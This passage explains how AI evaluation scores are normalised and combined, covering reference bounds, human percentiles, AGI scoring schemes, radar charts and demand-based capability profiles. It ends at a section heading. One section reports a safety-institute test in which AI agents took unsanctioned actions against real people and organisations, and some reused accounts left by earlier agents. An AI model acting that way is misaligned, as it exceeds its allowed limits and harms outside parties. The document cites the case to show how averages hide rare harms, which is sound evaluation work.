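A tester can avoid all of this by fixing the bounds in advance, and some tests have natural bounds. Longjohn and colleagues describe the formula used in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. It subtracts a low reference score from the raw score and divides the result by the difference between a high reference score and the low one. The low reference can be the score from random guessing. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 40% right has covered (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%, of the distance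 from guessing to a perfect score.

Longjohn and colleagues add that the high reference is harder to choose, and that a tester may want a floor well above the worst possible score. In their own analysis, they resampled the test questions many times and used the highest and lowest scores as the bounds, so the bounds again depended on the models in the study.

The bounds used to normalise a score can greatly change how much it counts. *AdSpark* (2026), a benchmark for advertising videos made by AI, normalises an aesthetic score with bounds of 4.0 and 7.0 and divides an image-quality score by 100. A gain of 0.3 on the aesthetic score therefore counts as much as 10 points of image quality. With bounds of 0 and 10, the same gain would count as much as 3 points.

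Rescaling scores by the full range of a scale also affects how they compare. *Socio-Foundation* rescales several ratings of simulated conversations to run from 0 to 100. The original scale runs from 0 to 10 for knowledge and from −5 to 5 for relationships, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0 for knowledge but 50 for relationships. If a raw 0 means that the conversation left the relationship unchanged, a model that had no effect on the relationship scores 50 out of 100.

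Instead of numbers, a tester can use two particular systems as the bounds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI company describes its first openly released model, normalises each benchmark score as

(*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Here *s* is the model's raw score, *f* is the score of a model that Reflection wanted at least to match, and *h* is the score of a stronger model used as the current target. The weaker model gets 0 and the stronger one gets 1. Reflection did not clip scores outside that range, so a model that beat the target on one benchmark kept its full score above 1.

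During development, Reflection replaced the upper reference with stronger models. In an invented example, the references score 40 and 60 and an early version of the new model scores 55, which normalises to 0.75. Later, the upper reference scores 70 and the new version scores 58, which normalises to 0.60. The model has improved, but its normalised score has fallen. Reflection says that its combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. It also held the references fixed when calculating each confidence interval, so, as it notes, the intervals leave out uncertainty in the references.

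Two-reference scaling also gives more weight to benchmarks on which the reference models score close together, an effect the report does not discuss. If the references score 80 and 82 on one benchmark and 30 and 70 on another, a one-point gain adds 0.5 to the normalised score on the first but only 0.025 on the second. Reflection used the combined score as a target for improving its model, so any benchmark on which its references were close would have had an outsized influence on development. When the references are closer together than the error in their scores, the normalised score means very little.

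### Comparing systems with people

Most people understand "better than 70% of adults" more easily than "0.83", so percentiles are attractive when the reference group is human. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, uses percentiles to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence.

The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The framework grades what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

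For each faculty, testers would give a system varied tasks that developers have not seen, so it cannot have learned the answers in training. An independent third party would audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are otherwise demographically representative. The system's score on each faculty would be the share of those people it outperforms.

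Existing tests alone are not enough to fill in such a profile. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many good tests of other faculties are already public. Their paper profiles hypothetical systems, and they also announced a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

They name three main sources of uncertainty in the scores: the tasks may be poor or too similar to one another, the tasks may fail to isolate the intended faculty or the system may have seen them before, and a system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. The human sample also adds some error. With a sample of 1,000 people, a system whose true position is the 50th percentile could easily come out at the 47th or the 53rd.

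The choice of people for the comparison sample matters as much as their number. The framework counts medical and legal knowledge as part of memory. A system that knew as much medicine as a first-year doctor would outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample but would rank near the bottom of a sample of doctors. Both percentiles would be correct, but a hospital would need the one that compares the system with doctors.

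### How percentiles compress differences

Percentiles also distort distances. Suppose people's scores on a faculty follow a normal curve, with most people near the middle. A system that improves from the mean to 0.1 standard deviations above it overtakes many people, and its percentile rises by 4 points, from 50 to 54. A system that improves from 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean makes ten times as much progress but overtakes hardly anyone, so its percentile rises by only 0.6 points, from 99.4 to almost 100.

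If a tester averages percentiles across faculties, a small gain on a middling faculty therefore raises the average more than a large gain on a strong one. This may suit a tester who wants to find where a system still lags behind people. It is a bad way to track a system that is already better than most people, because further progress barely changes its percentiles.

When scores are reported as the percentage of people outperformed, two systems get the same score if both do better than the best person in the sample. Under the normal curve, about one person in 4,300 scores more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a sample of 1,000 probably contains nobody who scores that high. A system 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and another 6 above it would then both outperform 100% of the sample.

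Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to reach the sample maximum on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also rises with sample size. On average, the best of 100 people scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A system that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean would therefore usually pass with a sample of 100 but fail with a sample of 10,000.

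Percentiles on separate faculties are easy to misread as comparisons with whole people. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. If people's scores on the ten faculties are normally distributed and correlate .50 with one another, only one person in 11 is below the median on all ten, so a system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people on every faculty. The misreading matters much less for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. At most 1% of people match or beat that system on any one faculty, so at most 10% do so on at least one of the ten, and the system outperforms at least 90% of people on all of them.

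### Norms made for children

Agents already receive scores based on human norms. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can behave like a child of a given age, which might be useful in a tutor. They built ten web-based tasks for agents, modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test. They then used the test's official norms for each age to convert the agents' raw scores to the IQ scale, on which the average child of that age scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

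Shen and colleagues simply told an agent based on GPT-5.4 to act as a seven-year-old and, in a separate run, as a 16-year-old. It earned 0.53 of the available points in the first run and 0.52 in the second. Its overall score was 2.07 standard deviations above the average for seven-year-olds, an IQ of about 131, but only 0.20 above the average for 16-year-olds, an IQ of 103. The runs differed in their starting questions, which depend on age, and in some of the agent's scores on individual tasks. But most of the 28-point drop in IQ must come from the norms, because older children do much better on such tests.

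Working memory gives a clearer example. The agent got full marks on both memory tasks at every age it acted, but its normalised score was 5.33 standard deviations above average at age seven and 4.47 at age 16. Someone who saw only the normalised scores might conclude that the agent had held back a little when acting older.

Under a normal curve, about one child in 20 million would score 5.33 standard deviations above the mean. No test publisher could examine enough children to establish what such a score looks like, so the figure is an extrapolation. The raw score supports only the conclusion that the tasks were too easy to measure the agent's limit.

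A more basic problem is that Shen and colleagues wrote new web tasks, because the clinical questions are protected, but used norms from children who took the original test. They point out that psychologists usually rely on published norms rather than recruit a small control group. That is sound practice when the questions are the same. But a norm table converts raw scores on one particular set of questions, so if the web tasks are easier or harder than the originals, every converted score is wrong by an unknown amount. Testing a few dozen children at each age on the web tasks would have shown how large the error is.

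Shen and colleagues report the raw scores next to the normalised ones, so readers can see these problems. The raw scores are better evidence for their main question, which is whether an agent's performance rises with the age it is told to imitate. Because norms rise with age, an agent that imitated every age perfectly would have an IQ of about 100 throughout. An IQ that falls as the imitated age rises can mean that the agent performed the same each time.

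### Scaling within one profile

Scaling within a profile compares each of an agent's scores with the agent's own average, once the axes are on a common scale, whereas all the methods so far compare the agent with something outside it. An agent with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a profile of +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Agents with scores of 30, 20 and 10 or 90, 89 and 88 get the same profile.

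After this normalisation, only the shape of each profile remains. That may be all the firm needs if it has already bought K and wants to know which jobs suit it best. But the firm cannot use such profiles to choose between agents, because an agent that scores 90, 80 and 70 has the same profile as one that scores 30, 20 and 10, despite being far better on every axis.

Scaling within a profile also creates negative correlations between axes. Suppose four hypothetical agents score (90, 80), (70, 64), (50, 40) and (30, 22) on reasoning and caution. The two axes correlate above .99, so the better reasoners are also more cautious. Subtracting each agent's own mean leaves (5, −5), (3, −3), (5, −5) and (4, −4). The correlation is then exactly −1, and a reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that agents trade reasoning off perfectly against caution.

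With more axes the effect is weaker but just as certain. After the subtraction, each agent's *k* scores add up to 0. A sum that is 0 for every agent has no variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of each axis with each of the others, where a covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If every axis has variance *v* and the average covariance is *c*, then

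0 = *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*.

Dividing by *kv* and rearranging gives an average correlation, *c*/*v*, of −1/(*k* − 1). This is −.50 for three axes, −.25 for five and −.11 for ten, whatever the agents are like. Dividing each agent's scores by its own standard deviation does not help, because the scores still add up to 0. If the variances are unequal, the average correlation can differ somewhat from −1/(*k* − 1), but the average covariance is still negative.

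Researchers should therefore calculate correlations between axes before scaling scores within profiles. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of .79, which was the evidence for a general factor. Scaling the same scores within each model's profile would lower the average to about −.09 and remove the general factor. In a study that scales five axes this way, a correlation of −.25 between autonomy and caution is not evidence of a trade-off, because five unrelated axes of equal variance would produce the same correlation.

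### How much the method matters in practice

Adding just one agent reversed the order of A and B, but the example has only two axes and A and B were nearly tied. Rankings can be much steadier with more data. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI, using 38 indicators. The index mixes several kinds of bounds. Scores for AI policy run from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 22, most scores for civil society involvement are relative to the highest score in the sample, and figures from outside sources are scaled by ordinary min–max.

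In an independent check, Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these combined one of seven normalisation methods, including z-scores and percentile ranks, with one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. The other five used only the order of the countries. For each country, they took the ranks from the 15 simplest calculations, dropped the highest and lowest, and published the range of the remaining 13. Norway was first throughout. China, officially 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, officially 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th.

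Those ranges reflect changes in both the weights and the normalisation. Changing the normalisation made relatively little difference as long as the index used ordinary averages. Changing the weights mattered more, and using an average that penalises uneven results mattered most.

This is good evidence that the choice of normalisation doesn't always affect a ranking much, but it may not carry over to AI agents. Adding one country to 135 rarely changes a standard deviation much, and with 38 indicators the odd effects of scaling each one partly cancel out. A profile of AI agents often has only a handful of axes and ten or so agents, and the strongest agents may have similar scores. The same kind of check would take little work for AI agents. If agent A ranks first under some reasonable methods and agent B under others, the tester should report them as tied.

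### Why normalise at all

Averaging raw scores also sets an exchange rate between them, and usually a worse one than normalising does. If the firm averaged K's raw scores, one extra step between requests for help would count as much as one percentage point of reasoning, only because of the units. Counting actions instead of steps could double or halve autonomy's weight in the average. A firm that needs a single ranking needs some exchange rate, and normalising at least lets it choose one.

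Normalisation can also remove real distortions. A raw score of 40% means something different on a test with four options per question than on one with open answers, and subtracting the score expected from guessing corrects for most of the difference. With human norms, a regulator who doesn't know a test can see whether a score is unusual. On a single axis, scaling with published bounds loses no information unless the tester clipped the scores, because a reader can calculate the raw scores from the scaled ones.

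### What to publish with a normalised score

Readers need the raw values most of all. With them, they can apply different bounds, leave out an agent or see that a large normalised gap comes from a tiny raw one. For example, the raw memory scores in Shen and colleagues' tables show that the agent had reached the test's maximum score.

Testers who report a score that depends on a reference group should also describe the group. For people, they should report how many there were, how they were recruited, and whether they had the same questions, instructions and tools as the agent. For AI agents, they should list the exact versions and harnesses and explain why they included each one. They should choose the group before seeing the results, since adding a single agent can change which agent ranks first.

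Papers should state the bounds next to the score, along with the direction of the scale and how values outside it are treated. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) applied four scoring rules to the same coding system on the same 522 tasks. The rules differed in whether they subtracted the score of an empty submission and in which ceiling they used. Different set-ups ranked the same under all four rules, but the system's average ranged from 0.297 to 0.322. That gap is about a quarter of the improvement the study reports from adapting reusable code. A reader comparing this system with one from another paper could easily mistake a change of scoring rule for progress.

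The date matters because reference groups become outdated. An agent one standard deviation above the average of the agents available in 2024 could be well below the average two years later. A developer that updates its references, as Reflection did, can rescore older versions against the new references, or keep one old set and report scores against both old and new.

A tester can report K's autonomy in one sentence that gives the raw result (20 steps between requests for help), the score relative to P, Q, R and S (+2.0, from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5), the versions and the month of the test. When two agents score closely, as A and B do, the tester can also publish how many points of reasoning a point of caution must be worth for the winner to change. A buyer who knows that B is the better choice if a point of caution is worth more than 1.33 points of reasoning can decide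 without relying on anyone's bounds.

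## Combining axes and runs into one score or picture

Even when the axes share a scale, combining them into a single number requires deciding how much each axis counts and what kind of average to take. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. A system's "AGI score" is its total out of 100 points, which are divided among ten domains. They published the scores behind the total, so readers can combine them differently.

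The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human ability tests. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and made each remaining domain worth 10 points.

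| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 or 58 |

The paper gives two totals for GPT-5, 58 and 57, because its tables differ on working memory. The summary table gives GPT-5 5 points for working memory. The detailed table gives it 4, made up of 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them. The project's website uses the lower total, 57.

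These scores are now out of date, since the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no model after GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better in an agent harness, especially on memory, but did not rescore it. The old table is still in use, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its scores for a frontier model from it. Rescoring would take some work, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. They expect people to grade systems by hand and to arrive at different estimates.

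### What equal weights assume

Equal weights assume that a point in any domain is worth the same as a point in any other. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 in total, taking GPT-5's total as 57. It gained 7 points out of 10 in reasoning and none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Putting all the weight on reasoning would make the overall gain 70 percentage points, while putting it all on speed would make it zero. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, though, because GPT-5 matches or beats it in every domain.

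The weights also depend on where one domain ends and the next begins. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their domains overlap. For example, recognising an image takes general knowledge as well as vision, and following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Visual processing is nominally worth 10 points, but another 4 points are for visual working memory, so a system that cannot process images loses at least 14 points.

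Overlap between axes also affects rankings. Suppose a profile has three axes with equal weights and equal variances, and two of them measure the same ability. If *A* is a system's standardised score on that ability and *B* is its standardised score on the third, unrelated axis, the total is 2*A* + *B*. The variance of 2*A* is 4 and the variance of *B* is 1, so the duplicated ability accounts for 80% of the variation in totals, even though the tester meant each axis to count for a third.

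Researchers who start from the same theory have chosen different sets of abilities to score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) includes only five task domains in its measure of generality and covers memory and speed in a separate comparison of performance. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) divides its generality score equally between two groups of abilities and includes a sensory and motor domain, much of which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. A century of factor analysis supports the claim that these abilities can be told apart in people, but it doesn't establish how many points each should be worth in a machine.

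Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they call their scheme one of many possible configurations. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has agreed on better ones, and a developer cannot easily tune them to favour its own model.

The choice of weights could still have consequences outside research. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. He proposes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The weights matter for every claim about how far along a system is, but not for the claim that it has reached 100%, since that requires full marks in every domain.

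### Averages that forgive weakness less

A weighted sum is compensatory, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics partly make up for its zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system which can store no new memories isn't general, however good its mathematics. He proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of means. For *n* scores between 0 and 1, the mean with exponent *p* is

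*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

The power mean with exponent *p* = 1 is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The lower the exponent, the more a low score pulls the result down. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

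| Mean | Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all exponents *p* from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. On the published domain scores, this lowers GPT-5 from a total of 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

Part of his argument is that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example. He also cites the positive correlations among people's test scores, but these are weak support, since they don't rule out that someone with a poor memory could get by with good notes. Whether strengths make up for weaknesses depends on the job. An agent with no lasting memory will fail a task that requires it to remember last week's instructions, but it can translate a page just as well without one. Developers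 use very long prompts in place of stored memories, and web search in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and brittle. That criticism is fair, but a brittle substitute may still be good enough for some work.

### The zero in GPT-5's profile

Scores of exactly zero are a more serious problem for Fourati's measure. If one score is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others are, and the harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore raises any score below one in a million to that value.

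The floor of one in a million largely determines the result. GPT-5's nine other scores, as proportions, multiply to 0.00907. Multiplying this by the floor and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, the 16% Fourati reports for the geometric mean. With a floor of 1%, the result would be 39%. The table repeats this calculation for his full measure, using the same domain scores.

| Value used for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
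|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 31% | 29% |
| 1% | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 50% | 49% |

Nothing about GPT-5 distinguishes the first three rows. The published scores go up in whole points, so the smallest score above zero in any domain is 10%, and a grader could not tell a true score of 1% from one of 0.0001%. If a grader gave GPT-5 one point for memory storage, its total would rise by one point and Fourati's measure would double. His formula also leaves the floor unclear, because it puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of one in a million would make the geometric mean about 10%. He reports 16%, which requires the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1.

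Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its memory storage score. The other nine domains have an arithmetic mean of 64% and a score of 59% on Fourati's measure. The variation among these nine, from 30% for speed to 100% for mathematics, lowers the score by only five points.

Fourati's measure is even more sensitive than an ordinary average to how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarises, counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40% would have become a single score of 20%. The arithmetic mean of the resulting nine domains would have been slightly higher, at 62%, but Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to 55%.

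Dividing the domains further lowers the scores. In an appendix, Fourati takes geometric means inside each domain, and GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%. Most of the drop comes from a zero on one test, working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, which is worth only one of the ten points for reasoning. Fourati concludes that the domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is an upper bound. But a tester who divides almost any ability finely enough will find a zero, so the low figures partly reflect how fine the divisions are.

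Fourati recommends publishing the whole curve and the ordinary average alongside his measure, and he accepts that no single number captures general intelligence. His criticism of the ordinary average is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues make it themselves. They warn that the total would mislead for a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and they recommend reporting the profile. A reader learns more from a memory storage score of 0 out of 10 than from a score of 24%, which a system that was mediocre at everything could also get.

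### Agreement with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati cites two difficult tests as outside support. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10% of them, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, which is close to his 7%.

This is very little evidence. It covers only two models, each compared with a different test, so it can't show whether the measure and a test rise together. A percentage of puzzles solved and an average of domain scores also have different units. If the puzzles had been somewhat easier, GPT-5 might have solved 58% of them, and the same reasoning would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

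Fourati's second example does not fit this pattern. He applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% although it solved only 31.1% of ARC-AGI-2. Its arithmetic mean was 72%, so the choice of mean made little difference, because none of its scores was near zero. ARC-AGI-2 was one of the 17 benchmarks, so it could not serve as an independent check on this score.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have since risen quickly, and according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model reached 90.4% in July 2026. Nobody has published its scores on the ten domains, but under Fourati's measure a system with a zero in one domain can score at most about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine. A model that solved nearly all the puzzles but stored no memories would therefore still score low on his measure. This would not be a fault in either measure, since the puzzles never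 tested memory storage, but it means that agreement with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was not evidence for his way of averaging.

### The area of a radar chart

In a radar chart, the axes are spokes from a centre, and the scores marked on them are joined into a polygon. Readers tend to take in the polygon as a whole, so its area acts as an implicit combined score with strange properties, even though the chart seems to avoid the choice of an average by showing every axis.

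With four axes, neighbouring spokes meet at right angles, so the polygon consists of four right-angled triangles. Each has an area of half the product of two neighbouring scores. Adding them gives

area = ½(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₁) = ½(*r*₁ + *r*₃)(*r*₂ + *r*₄).

If an agent scores 5, 1, 5 and 1 on the four axes of a radar chart, its polygon has an area of ½ × 10 × 2 = 10. Reordering the axes so that the scores are 5, 5, 1 and 1 increases the area to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. The agent looks almost twice as good because its two high scores are now next to each other. Area also grows with the square of the scores, so doubling every score makes the polygon four times as large.

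The order of the axes also matters when there are more of them. If we draw GPT-5's ten scores (with 4 for working memory) in the order of the table above, the products of neighbouring scores add up to 373. Different scores get multiplied if we put strong domains next to weak ones, in this order: reasoning, retrieval, reading and writing, storage, mathematics, speed, knowledge, vision, working memory and hearing.

 
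The sum falls to 243, and the polygon loses about a third of its area although no score has changed.

Radar charts also show uncertainty poorly. The margin of error becomes a band around each agent's polygon, and with three agents the bands cover one another. A dot plot shows uncertainty better. Each axis has a row with a straight scale, a dot marks each agent's score, and a line through the dot shows the 95% interval. K solved 76 of its 100 reasoning problems, so its line would run from about 68% to 84%. Its caution score of 35 out of 50 is less certain, so that line would be longer, from 57% to 83%. The order of the rows doesn't matter, and an overall score can have its own row.

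### Averages that hide rare acts

Most scores in a profile are already averages over many runs, and this can hide as much as averaging over axes. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents built on seven models in a hacking exercise in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

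| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

If a clean run counts as 1 and any other run as 0, the average is 112/122, or 0.92. That would look like a good score on a "staying within limits" axis, but it hides the difference between Mythos 5, with 79% clean runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 97%. A run with one minor lapse also gets the same zero as a run with a serious attack. AISI tested the models with open internet access and some safety filters off, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

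The severity of an agent's mistakes can matter more than their frequency. Suppose one agent makes a £20 mistake in 8% of its runs, and another makes a £50,000 mistake in 0.1% of its runs. The first costs its owner an average of £1.60 per run and the second £50, even though the second fails far less often. The second agent would also have an 89% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 122 runs (0.999¹²² ≈ 0.89).

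### What a clean record shows

A perfect record still limits how common an event can be. If an agent does something harmful in a proportion *q* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If K sends no payment to the wrong account in 50 tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, a firm that makes 200 payments a month would see 12 go to the wrong account. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

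For the five models without incidents in AISI's test, the rule gives 3/44, or about 7%. That figure applies to the five as a group, in the mix that AISI ran. If they had about nine runs each, the exact bound for any one of them is about 28%, so the test gives little reason to call a particular model safe. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 33% here, because it is less accurate for small *n*.)

Independence between runs is also a strong assumption. AISI found that some agents discovered and used accounts and files an earlier agent had left behind, so one run could affect the next. The rule also applies only to the kinds of situation in the test.

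### When one score is enough

Despite these problems, a single score has advantages. When a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, an average keeps most of the information in the profile and is less noisy than any one axis. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports a range with each model's score on its capability index. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144.3 (141.7 to 150.5), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 (144.2 to 152.6) and GPT-5.4 scores 156.2 (153.7 to 163.8). GPT-5.4 is well ahead, but the order of the other two is uncertain because their ranges overlap.

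A single score with weights fixed in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering result. If two equally good agents are tested on ten independent axes, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a supplier can often find one to advertise. A buyer who chooses by looking at a chart of all ten scores still weights the axes, but doesn't write the weights down.

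A total works well for drawing up a shortlist or following progress over several years, where a mistake about one axis matters little, but it can hide a weakness that matters for a particular job. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.5 three points ahead of every other model on its overall index, with the highest accuracy it had recorded on a test of knowledge, but found that the model trailed other leading models on hallucination, meaning invented answers. A firm that wants help with legal research might prefer a model that invents fewer answers, even if its total is lower.

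Developers also need the separate scores, because a total doesn't show what to fix. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses the ten domains to find where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lose points, then estimates whether closing each gap would take ordinary engineering or a breakthrough.

For irreversible actions, the firm should start with the worst cases. Before giving K access to payments, it should ask what the worst thing K did in testing was, how many runs there were, and how high the true rate of such harm could be. If K emptied an account in one of 50 runs, its average on the other 49 is irrelevant. If nothing went wrong, the firm can compare the 6% bound with what a wrong payment would cost, and either run more tests or cap the amount K can send without approval.

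## Profiles inferred from what tasks demand

An average score depends on how hard the test was as well as on the agent. K solved 76 of its 100 reasoning problems, but if the firm had added 50 easy ones, K might have solved 126 of 150, or 84%. Neither figure helps much in predicting whether K could do a new kind of task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares such averages to knowing that a high jumper clears 85% of attempts. It would be more useful to know that the jumper can clear two metres, because we could then predict the result at any height.

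To build this kind of profile, a tester rates how much each task demands on each axis, then finds the level of demand at which the agent starts to fail.

### From demand ratings to ability levels

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which they describe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

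They wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Length matters because ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though each needs the same arithmetic. Each rubric runs from level 0 (not needed) to level 5 or above, with three example tasks per level. For example, if Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away, the question of where she will look for it might be level 4 for working out what other people think and level 0 for arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

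GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models answered the questions. To find a model's level on, say, knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues dropped every question that demanded more of something else. They then calculated the share of correct answers at each level of demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is

chance of success = σ(*s* × (ability − demand)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

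The number *s* sets how steeply the curve falls. Since σ(0) = .5, the ability level is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B on natural science, this level was 4.3. The model will still fail some questions at level 3 and answer some correctly at level 5.

Llama got 62% of these questions right. Repeating the level-5 questions many times would pull that average below 40%, but the share correct at each level and the ability level would stay the same.

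In the resulting profiles, larger models scored higher on knowledge, and models trained to reason step by step scored higher on logic and arithmetic. Reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

The ratings can also reveal faults in benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded a good deal of most other abilities, so a low score could have many causes.

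### When one demand is too high

In an invented example, a task demands reasoning at level 4 and knowledge at level 2, and an agent has reasoning at level 3 and knowledge at level 5. The agent's average is 4 and the task's is 3, so comparing averages predicts success. If the agent has to meet every demand, it will fail, because its reasoning is one level too low and its extra knowledge doesn't make up for that.

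Many tasks fall between these extremes. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers the whole range. The agent's margin on each axis is its ability minus the demand, which here gives −1 for reasoning and +3 for knowledge. Their "soft minimum" combines the margins *m* as

−(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ*m*)).

The combined margin is the ordinary average of the margins when τ is close to 0, and it approaches the lowest margin as τ grows. Applying σ to the combined margin gives the chance of success, apart from a constant that adjusts for the test's overall difficulty.

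| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | +1 | 73% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −0.33 | 42% |
| Lowest margin | −1 | 27% |

The same profile can lead to opposite predictions, depending on whether strengths are assumed to compensate for weaknesses. That assumption holds for some tasks and not others. Prunty and colleagues point out that careful planning can make up for a poor memory of what one meant to do, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned how.

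### Predicting success on new tasks

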